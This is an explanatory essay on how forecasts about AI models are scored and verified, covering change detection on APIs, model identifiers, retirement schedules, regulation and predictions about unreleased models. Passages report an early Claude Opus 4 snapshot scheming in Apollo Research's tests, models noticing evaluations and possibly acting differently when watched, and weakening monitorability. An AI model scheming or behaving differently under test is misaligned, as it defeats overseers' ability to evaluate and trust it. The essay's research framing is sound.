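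To measure how sensitive log-probability tracking is, the researchers made 290 slightly altered copies of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They scored each test by the probability that it would rate an altered copy as more different from the original than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, Model Equality Testing 0.670, and repeating 100 multiple-choice algebra questions 0.878. Running the tests hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 for log-probability tracking, $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for the algebra questions. The alterations were deliberately hard to detect, which puts Model Equality Testing at a disadvantage because it was built to catch model swaps and heavy rounding.

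Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Hourly monitoring means 8,760 tests a year, so at the usual 5 per cent level it would raise about 440 false alarms a year for a model that never changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a running measure of difference exceeds a threshold, which the tester sets to keep false alarms rare.

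For the 189 endpoints, the researchers compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24 and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical token rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The difference in the "Sorry" example was only 0.08. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but these thresholds limited it to large shifts in the field, so its count is probably too low.

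One study reported 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which developers might expect to be especially stable because the published weights don't change. Endpoints averaged 0.86 changes a year, with the highest rates at Fireworks (2.2) and Lambda (1.9). The researchers asked four providers about some of the changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not answer.

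The researchers tracked 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, and none of the suspected changes occurred there. This is some evidence that OpenAI's API had no large shifts in the second half of 2025. But if changes arrive at random, finding none in 6.9 years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year. One of the 19 endpoints served gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A later experiment reported an effect in that snapshot that vanished between May and June 2026, but the monitoring ended before then, so it can't settle that claim.

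### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log-probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the text of the answer. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token.

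The test works because of what temperature does to a tie. If two tokens have scores that differ by d, the software picks the higher-scoring one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. With an exact tie, d is 0 and each token comes up half the time at any temperature above zero. Suppose that a small update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability moves from 50 to 50.25 per cent, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it moves to 73 per cent, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99 per cent. An even mixture of two answers has become a single answer, and a handful of requests is enough to see it.

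Low temperature hides small changes to a model when the prompt is an ordinary one, where one token clearly leads. If that token's logit is ahead by 1.0, the software picks it practically every time at a temperature of 0.01, and an update that narrows the lead to 0.99 makes no visible difference. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes impossible to detect from such a prompt, while a small change in almost any direction becomes ever easier to detect from a prompt where the top tokens are tied.

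The researchers found many exact ties, even though scores can take so many values that ties should be almost impossible. They attribute the ties to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and to numerical variation in serving. To find them, they sent each endpoint up to 1,000 very short prompts, three times each at temperature zero, and kept those that produced more than one answer. This worked on 73 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints.

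One method monitors an endpoint by recording 50 answers to each of up to five border inputs, then later sending each input three more times. In tests on altered open-weight models, it was nearly as accurate as log-probability tracking. It would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, whereas the closest other text-only method needed $67 to reach slightly lower accuracy.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the original mixture for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. One change matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026 the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model twice the size. This is the best evidence that the method detects real changes outside the laboratory.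 Two more changes, to a DeepSeek model on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, came around the time that Together redirected the same model to a newer version. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other hosts may have made a similar swap, but they have no confirmation.

Eight changes in 23 days on 53 endpoints is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from log-probability tracking. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers chose inexpensive endpoints for this study and the two studies used different thresholds. In both studies, though, hosts of open-weight models changed what they served often enough to matter for a prediction with a deadline several months away.

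### A positive result does not identify the cause

An identity test can show that a model's answers have changed, but the cause could be new weights, a new system prompt, different rounding or a software fault. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often configuration changes alone set off such a test. They studied relays, resellers that pass customers' requests to a model provider and may secretly substitute a cheaper model.

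Their test relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. Asked to pick a number, letter or colour from a list, a model picks some options more often than others, and these preferences differ between models. The researchers collected 1,000 answers to each of five such questions from a trusted source, then compared them with 50 answers per question from the relay. The 250 requests to the relay cost between $0.003 and $0.048. For four models they examined closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time when it compared each with itself and with 15 others.

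The researchers then kept the right model and changed only its instructions or settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 per cent of the audits with a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit. DeepSeek's Flash model passed no more than 1 per cent after instructions such as one to answer in lower case, and GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, such as a new persona. If a forecast is about the weights, many of these results are false alarms. If it is about the whole served configuration, the test has correctly found a change, although the predicted behaviour may be the same.

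During a rollout, a tester who has recorded the answers of both the old and the new version can use the proportions of answers in a new sample to estimate roughly how much of the traffic each version is handling. In simulations with an even split, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. This works only if the service assigns each request to a version separately, so a judge whose account stayed with one version throughout would get a misleading estimate.

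### What the tests can miss

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test prompts, since few ordinary users send the single letter "x" every hour, and send them to the old model. The log-probability paper argues that this evasion would probably leave inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would harm a provider more than admitting to an update. The risk of getting caught may deter a large company more than an anonymous reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to resellers, cautions that a pass should not be taken as proof of faithful service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

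Changes that a provider isn't trying to hide can also escape detection. Most identity tests send neutral prompts through an API, whereas a prediction may concern sensitive requests in a chat app. The table compares an identity test of this kind with a behaviour test that uses the forecaster's own prompts in the product named in the prediction.

| What changes | Identity test with neutral prompts, through the API | Behaviour test with the prediction's own prompts |
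|---|---|---|
| New weights behind the API and the app | Usually detects it, unless the change is very small | Detects it if the behaviour moves far enough for the sample size |
| Coarser rounding of the weights | Often detects it | Detects it only if the behaviour moves |
| New system prompt in the chat app | Misses it | Detects it if the behaviour moves |
| A filter on risky requests | Misses it, because the prompts don't trigger the filter | Detects it if the prompts trigger the filter |
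| A router that diverts sensitive messages | Misses it, because the prompts aren't sensitive | Detects it if the router diverts the prompts |
| Shorter answers from the same weights | Misses it if the test looks only at the first token | Detects it only if the prediction concerns length |

The cheapest tests also depend on access that providers can withdraw. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out single-token requests there, although its own API still accepted them. Border inputs work only if the tester can see the model's first output token. A reasoning model's first token is part of its reasoning, which some providers hide. For this reason, Chauvin and colleagues could not test gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock, even though OpenAI has published the weights of both.

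Changes are even harder to detect in chat products, which generally don't let users set the temperature or see log-probabilities. Results from API tests may not apply to them either. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5, when used through the ChatGPT interface, was more likely to flatter than to push back and averaged nearly one flattering behaviour per turn, whereas helpful behaviour had clearly prevailed in their October API run. The two measures cover somewhat different behaviours, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the difference between the products, but it is a good reason to test the product the forecaster named.

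For a chat product, an outsider's only option is usually to run a behaviour test by hand in the app, with memory switched off and a new conversation for each prompt. At a minute per prompt, 431 prompts would take just over seven hours. On 28 April 2025, OpenAI was rolling back GPT-4o over about 24 hours, so roughly 30 per cent of the traffic could have moved from one version to the other during a test of that length.

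## Does a version identifier prove which model was tested?

A judge with API access can read the model identifier returned with each answer, but it doesn't prove which model was tested. The provider's server writes the identifier, and the judge cannot check it against the weights, system prompt and filters that produced the text.

### What a chain of custody needs

A chain of custody for an AI model is a checkable link from the model a company evaluated to the model it serves to users, like the record in a criminal trial that connects the sample a laboratory tested to the one the police collected. Forecasters depend on that link whenever they use a figure from a safety report to predict what the public model will do.

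Abraham and Bucknall tried to trace this chain at nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions about each company, covering topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations. It has four more questions for seven hosts, including Amazon Bedrock, Azure and Replicate. The table gives the results most relevant to the chain. Only seven of the nine companies also run a chatbot.

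| What the company offers | How many do |
|---|---|
| Model names that contain a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that stays fixed | 5 of 9 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| The identity of the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Published safety figures, such as refusal rates | 7 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a snapshot developers can call | 1 of 9, and only in part |
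| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to check that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but they don't link those results to a specific model version that customers can call.

One of the two researchers answered every question, using public documentation, terms of service and ordinary API requests, and logged more than 270 pieces of evidence. When all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result. The other researcher then audited the evidence behind each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. The paper also gives the number of companies that document behaviour changes version by version as four in the text but three in the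 score beside it. An error of that size could easily affect a mid-range count, but it is less of a concern for the zeros, which a single counterexample would have overturned.

### Where the chain breaks for GPT-5

OpenAI earned the most points of any company, 23 out of 37, and Abraham and Bucknall use its GPT-5 model as their worked example. The GPT-5 system card gives safety scores by type of harm for several variants, under names such as gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not specify which dated snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor who wanted to check them would have to guess.

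Suppose the auditor guesses, runs similar prompts and gets a worse result than OpenAI reported. The dated snapshot may differ from the model in the card, OpenAI may have put different filters around it, or the auditor's prompts may be harder. The auditor also can't tell which edition of OpenAI's usage policy applied during the evaluation, because the policy covers the whole service and is not tied to a version. A forecaster who took a refusal rate from the card and predicted that the dated snapshot would match it could lose points for any of these reasons.

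The contract may also restrict the auditor. Six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to build competing products. Such clauses probably pose little risk to somebody who scores predictions for a hobby or a journal, but companies do enforce them. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under one in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

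Anthropic came closest to documenting a complete chain from identifier to tested model. Its identifiers are fixed, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall still gave it only partial credit, because some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest result from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. The maximum is useful for finding the worst case but is a poor guide to how the released snapshot will behave.

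A reporting standard could fix the naming problem with fairly little effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reports on chemical and biological risks, asks companies to specify which of the versions they tested were identical to the deployed model. If none was, they must say so and estimate how far the tested and deployed versions differ in capability. Under this standard, OpenAI would have had to settle the auditor's first doubt in the GPT-5 card. The auditor would still have to trust OpenAI that the server was running the named snapshot. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) finds the same weakness in claims about the security of hosted models, where a claim may be sound but the identifier may not reliably refer to the configuration that was tested.

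### Names made from the model itself

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, uses a stronger identifier. It labels each version of a model with a content hash, a short string calculated from the files. Changing even one bit of the files produces a completely different string. Replicate also keeps older versions available under their hashes, so an evaluator who wrote down the hash in March can request the same files in September. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent elsewhere in their sample, and they take Replicate's practice as proof that the obstacle elsewhere is not technical.

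A host can point an alias to new weights, as DeepSeek did repeatedly, but if it reuses a hash for new files, anyone who holds those files can discover the mismatch. A company with secret weights could also publish a hash, since the hash reveals nothing useful about them, and could include the same hash in its safety report and API replies.

A hash may not prove that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the evaluated one, as Abraham and Bucknall think it does. The customer receives a hash and an answer but cannot calculate the hash from the answer, so a dishonest host could run a cheaper model and attach the old hash. The hash does replace a vague label with a precise claim, so a host that served a different model would find it hard to plead a misunderstanding.

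The scorecard's totals don't show this difference. Replicate scored three out of four on the questions for hosts, the same as Azure, Groq and three others, because the scoring for those questions gives a content hash the same credit as any other identifier that never changes.

### Missing proof is weak evidence of a swap

No company in the sample offers the outside check, so its absence is no reason to suspect a particular provider of substituting models. Abraham and Bucknall similarly attribute the low scores they report to a lack of public evidence rather than to misconduct.

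Monitoring the models gives more direct evidence. Hourly monitoring in 2025 found no large shift on any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although it would have missed small ones. Huang, however, found signs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed under a fixed identifier. Both findings could be true if large developers generally keep the weights fixed and adjust the filters and software around them. A judge can reasonably accept a dated identifier from a large developer as good evidence of which weights produced the answers, but as much weaker evidence of the rest of the served configuration.

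### Identifiers expire

Even a trustworthy identifier is useful only while the provider still answers requests for it. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model, three days later. (OpenAI has since reused the name for other coding products.) AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers with Codex in their abstracts and described this as an underestimate. After an outcry, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access for a limited period. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives two shutdown dates for one Codex model, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. The second may be when the extended access ended.

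The essay pointed out that a researcher who gets a different result from a newer model can't tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong. It also warned that OpenAI maintained dated snapshots for only three months, but OpenAI kept the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 until 26 March 2026. The June 2023 snapshot was due to close on 23 October 2026, and Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that OpenAI switched off old versions of GPT-4 that day. OpenAI had already shut down the matching GPT-3.5 snapshots in September 2024. Outsiders therefore can no longer use OpenAI's standard API to repeat the comparison that Chen, Zaharia and Zou made in 2023, or to settle a prediction about either GPT-4 snapshot.

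OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in stages. On 29 January OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using the model until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. OpenAI automatically moved custom GPTs that relied on a retired model to the closest newer one. A judge who returned to one of these custom GPTs after 3 April would have got an answer from a different model, much as with Google's redirected names.

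On 17 February OpenAI also shut down the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which left developers with no ordinary way to access the undated versions that ChatGPT users had used in the spring of 2025. Two dated snapshots of GPT-4o from 2024 remain available, and OpenAI will shut them down on 14 January 2027.

The auditor in the GPT-5 example also has little time left, because gpt-5-2025-08-07 shuts down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 became unavailable on the company's API on 30 November, fourteen months after its release.

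### How much warning a forecaster gets

Providers publish minimum notice periods for retiring models. If a snapshot's retirement has not been announced, a forecaster can count on it remaining available for that long. The table combines OpenAI's policies with Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched on Amazon Bedrock before 7 September 2026.

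| Service | Minimum notice before shutdown |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI's API, specialised variants and image models | 3 months |
| OpenAI's API, previews | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's API, publicly released models | 60 days |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months, and at least 12 months after launch |

Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each model, usually a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2 it is 9 November 2027, so that model will probably still be available to test a prediction due next summer. Some models stay in service past the date, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic could have retired from 15 October 2026.

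OpenAI's minimum notice periods are not guaranteed, because it reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down the two GPT-4o snapshots in three months. That is half the notice it promises for generally available models, unless it counts GPT-4o as a specialised variant, and its list does not explain the difference. Someone who wrote a prediction about gpt-4o-2024-11-20 on 1 October, with a deadline of 1 March, could have relied on the published policy and still had no model to test at the deadline. The minimums don't cover ChatGPT, where OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice for GPT-4o, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

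API changes can also make a test impossible to run. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Older versions of the API still accept it for older models, but reject any value other than the default for Claude 4.7 and later. Nobody can therefore test a prediction about "Claude Opus 4.7 at temperature zero", even though the model is still available.

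### One model, several retirement dates

Abraham and Bucknall noted that Claude 3 Haiku lasted 143 days longer on Bedrock than on Anthropic's API, where it was retired on 20 April 2026. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* listed 23 August as the model's shutdown date on Google's cloud.

The extra time was of limited use to a judge. Once AWS marks a model as "Legacy", new customers cannot start using it, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without a request. AWS marked Claude 3 Haiku as Legacy in most regions on 10 March, so a judge who first turned to Bedrock in late April could not have used it there. In Canada, however, AWS did not mark the model as Legacy until 15 October and set the end date at 27 November, 221 days after Anthropic's. A judge who knew to use the Canadian servers could probably have run the test after the American ones had closed to new customers.

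The same gap now exists for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bedrock plans to serve it until 8 April 2027, but only to customers who were using it before 8 October 2026.

### Saved weights

A company can keep a model's weights after retiring it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed this as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

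Anthropic did not promise to let people use the old models again, although it hopes to at some point. It retires them because the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. Stored weights can therefore help settle a disputed prediction only if Anthropic agrees to run the test or lets someone else run it. Even then, the weights might not be enough, because a faithful repeat might also require the old system prompt, filters and serving software. Developers may be able to pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown, by arrangement with its sales team, but few people would do that just to score a prediction.

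Models with public weights avoid most of this problem. Anyone can download a copy and keep it, which is why AI Snake Oil recommended them to researchers after the Codex withdrawal.

### When the law requires a new report

Legislators have begun to require companies to document modified models, though more for regulators and the public than for forecasters. In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

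Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), commit to keeping their model documentation up to date and giving relevant information to firms that build on the model. A forecaster outside those firms may never see that information. The code's stricter *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models that pose "systemic risk" and treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the sequence as lighter tests at set points during development, a full risk assessment before release, and another before the company updates its Model Report, which sets out the model's risks.

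The EU rules are vaguer about how large a change must be before any of this applies. Abraham and Bucknall complain that terms such as "material change" rarely come with a behavioural threshold. The Commission's guidelines give a rough threshold for a substantial modification, but it is measured in computing power and meant mainly for fine-tuning. Such a threshold would miss any edit to a system prompt, including the one that led to Grok's remarks about South Africa.

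California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The duty is already in force and, according to National Law Review, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Unlike much of the EU paperwork, these reports are public, so a judge could use one to establish that a modified version exists. Whether an update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025 counts as substantial is open to argument, and OpenAI expected that change to be subtle.

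### Three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace words like "material" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a benchmark suite, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
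| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget for answers, or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Log the change publicly within a fixed time |

The component trigger would help judges most, because it depends on what the company did and needs no measurement. It would have produced a dated entry for OpenAI's Sunday night prompt edit, which the release notes left out. But its list of components does not include numerical precision or the serving software, so the compiler fault that made Claude drop its most probable token in 2025 would have counted only if it changed the answers enough to set off the drift trigger.

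The drift threshold would be hard to set because models differ widely in how much their answers vary from run to run, as Huang's repeat runs showed. A single threshold would raise constant false alarms about some models and miss real changes in others. The proposal's numbers are only illustrations, and Abraham and Bucknall leave open which behaviours should count. They also expect companies to tune their models to the fixed prompts while behaviour on other prompts drifts. Changing the prompts regularly, or giving trusted outsiders a secret set, would reduce that problem but not remove it.

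Companies would probably object to the cost and to losing the freedom to make quiet fixes. Aviation and medicine already have rules for reporting changes, which shows that such duties are workable in fast-moving technical fields, though editing a chatbot's tone is very different from modifying an aircraft. Abraham and Bucknall pair the triggers with legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Without that protection, a company could file a drift report while its terms of service barred outsiders from checking the figures.

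## How can a prediction concern a model that has not been released?

Fixed identifiers and dated changelogs help only with models that already exist. Many predictions are about unreleased models, for example how often Anthropic's next Claude will refuse a chemistry question. That model has no identifier yet, and its developer may not have finished training it. The forecaster therefore has to describe the model, and a judge has to decide later which released model fits the description.

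### Four ways to describe the target

The simplest way to describe an unreleased model is by name, as in "the model that OpenAI sells as GPT-7". Anyone can check whether a model with that name has appeared. But the developer picks the name, and may give it to a smaller model than people expected or never use it. A developer can also release one model under two names, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. A prediction about how readily "Anthropic's new model" helps with hacking could be true of one release and false of the other.

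A forecaster can identify a future model by its release date instead of its name. "The first model that Anthropic releases after 1 January 2027" will almost certainly refer to something, though it may be a small, cheap model when the forecaster meant the flagship. "Releases" also needs a definition. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to participants in a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. People can disagree about whether that counts as a release, so a forecaster who hasn't defined the term in advance will have to argue about it when the prediction is scored.

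A third kind of description specifies what the model can do, as in "any model that scores above 50 per cent on a certain benchmark". This suits many arguments about AI safety, which concern what happens once models become capable enough, whoever builds them. But a score depends on the model's training data and on how much computing power the tester allows. The first model to pass the threshold may also not be available outside the company that built it.

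The broadest predictions cover all models of a kind, such as all reasoning models that large developers release in 2027. One exception refutes such a prediction. To confirm it, a judge has to test every model that qualifies, which is expensive and requires a precise definition of the kind.

### Same facts, different verdicts

In April 2025 OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini together. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), by the non-profit ARC Prize, reports how they did on ARC Prize's benchmark of puzzles that people find easy and computers find hard. At medium reasoning effort, o3 solved 53 per cent of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark's first edition, and o4-mini solved 42 per cent.

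Suppose a forecaster said in March, with probability 0.8, that OpenAI's April reasoning models would reach 50 per cent at medium effort. This forecast could mean three things.

| Wording | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the models will reach 50 per cent | True, because o3 did | 0.04 |
| All of the models will reach 50 per cent | False, because o4-mini did not | 0.64 |
| The first of the models will reach 50 per cent | No verdict, because the two came out together | None |

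The third wording would have been false if OpenAI had released o4-mini a day earlier, and true if it had released o3 a day earlier. A forecaster who did not specify the reasoning effort would have faced another dispute, because o3 scored only 41 per cent at low effort.

The wording should also change the probability. Suppose that each new model has a probability r of showing some behaviour, independently of the others, and that n models fit the description. Then

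- the first model shows it with probability r
- at least one model shows it with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ
- all the models show it with probability rⁿ

If each of three models independently has a 0.6 chance of showing the predicted behaviour, the chance is 0.6 that a given model shows it, about 0.94 that at least one does, and about 0.22 that all do. With six models, the chance for at least one rises above 0.99 and the chance for all falls below 0.05. Models from one developer share data and methods, so they tend to behave alike, which brings these probabilities closer to 0.6. Still, a forecaster who states 0.6 for "the next generation of models" has given a sensible probability for only one of the three readings. The forecaster also has to guess how many models companies will release.

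### When the tested model is not the released one

Forecasters often base predictions about a coming model on early test results, but the model tested may never be released. In December 2024, for example, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 within the benchmark's cost limit, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. When OpenAI released o3 four months later, it confirmed that the released model was different from the one tested.

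ARC Prize lists several differences between the released model and the earlier version, which it now calls o3-preview. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, added the ability to read images, and reduced the computing power available for each answer. OpenAI had included 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in o3-preview's training, but said that it had not directly trained the released model on the benchmark.

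Someone who read the December result and gave a probability of 0.9 that "o3" would score at least 70 per cent would have a Brier score of 0.01 on the preview and 0.81 on the released model at medium effort. The prediction would be harder to judge at high effort, where o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82 per cent of those right. The prediction would be true if only the answered puzzles counted, but o3's score would be about 30 per cent if missing answers counted as wrong. ARC Prize left the high-effort results off its leaderboard because o3 had returned too few answers, and noted that the puzzles it finished tended to be the easier ones.

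When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, it announced a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, not the model whose weights Meta published (announcement reproduced in Willison, *Llama 4*). A few days later LMArena, the organisation behind the ranking, said that Meta had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. LMArena also promised to add the public version and change its rules (statement quoted in Willison, 2025).

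The public version then ranked below several older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prediction that Maverick would outrank Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been right for the version Meta entered in the Arena but wrong for the public one. Meta had disclosed the difference in its announcement and in the name of the Arena entry, so a careful judge could have noticed it on the first day.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that two versions shared the name Claude Mythos Preview, an early internal checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) and a much stronger one from April 2026. Some critics said that Mythos Preview was hardly better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that this was roughly true of the early checkpoint, which some benchmarks had used, but not of the version that Project Glasswing's participants received.

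The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview on two simulated company networks. It reported that the checkpoint solved one network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A prediction that Mythos Preview would never solve the second network would have looked correct until this test.

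### A developer's forecast about Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025. Its tests look for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. The snapshot schemed more often than any model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally.

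Anthropic published the advice in the system card for Claude Opus 4. It thought that most, but not all, of the problem came from a fault it had not yet corrected in that snapshot, which made the model too willing to obey harmful system prompts. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but it believed, based on similar scenarios of its own, that this model's behaviour was "roughly in line with other deployed models".

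This was a developer's forecast about a test that nobody had yet run. Apollo later ran it. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares the early snapshot with the released model on seven tasks. When the prompt told the model to pursue its goal above everything else, the overall rate of scheming did not differ significantly between the two, and the released model did better on four tasks and worse on three. When the prompt gave a goal without that pressure, or no goal at all, the released model's rate was roughly half the snapshot's, but still higher than that of any of Anthropic's Sonnet models.

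Whether Anthropic's forecast came true depends on what "other deployed models" means. The Sonnet models count against the forecast if it means all of them, but other companies' models might support it if it means at least some. Apollo noted, for example, that it had not yet tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it judged the snapshot's rates to be unusually high. Anthropic gave no probability or threshold, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the forecast.

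The comparison also shows which predictions would have held after the checkpoint changed. The prediction that Opus 4 would scheme more than the Sonnet models without being pushed was true of both versions, but the prediction that it would do so as often as the early snapshot was false of the later version. A comparison between models held up better than a rate here, although a single case can't show that this is usually true.

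Apollo also warned that models increasingly notice when a test is artificial. In 2025 its superficial check found that models recognised a test and acted on that knowledge in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The two figures come from different tests, and only the first measures whether models acted on what they noticed. If a model does act differently when it suspects a test, an early result may be a poor guide to its behaviour with ordinary users, even if the developer releases the same weights.

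The institute's work suggests that newer models are getting harder to oversee in general. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used tests that the institute ran before models' release to track the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent. They report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. It is plausible that the released models will be harder to monitor too, but testing that forecast requires a second measurement after release.

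### A warning can make itself false

A developer saves many checkpoints and chooses which one to release. If somebody publishes a prediction that the next model will misbehave in a certain way, the developer can train against that behaviour before release. A prediction that was correct when the forecaster made it may therefore be false by the time a judge tests it.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes what people do and so invalidates itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call a prediction's influence on its own target "performativity". They give traffic forecasts as an example of predictions that defeat themselves. If an app predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

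Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. In their framework, the data depend on which model is in use, because people react to its predictions. In the standard theory, a predictive model is judged against data from a world that its predictions don't change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that when predictions do affect the data, a model can predict well either by learning, which means describing the present world more accurately, or by steering, which means moving the world towards the prediction.

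Unlike most forecasters, a developer predicting its own model's behaviour can change the model to match the forecast. If a company announces that its next model will refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of dangerous requests, it can keep training until the model does. A good score would then be useful evidence that the company can control refusals on that list, but little evidence of how well it understands the model.

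Outsiders face the opposite problem. Let p be the published probability that a coming model will misbehave, and let R(p) be the probability that it does so after the developer has read the forecast. A published forecast is accurate if p = R(p). Suppose that the model would misbehave with probability 0.8 if nobody published anything, and that the developer works harder on the problem the more alarming the forecast is:

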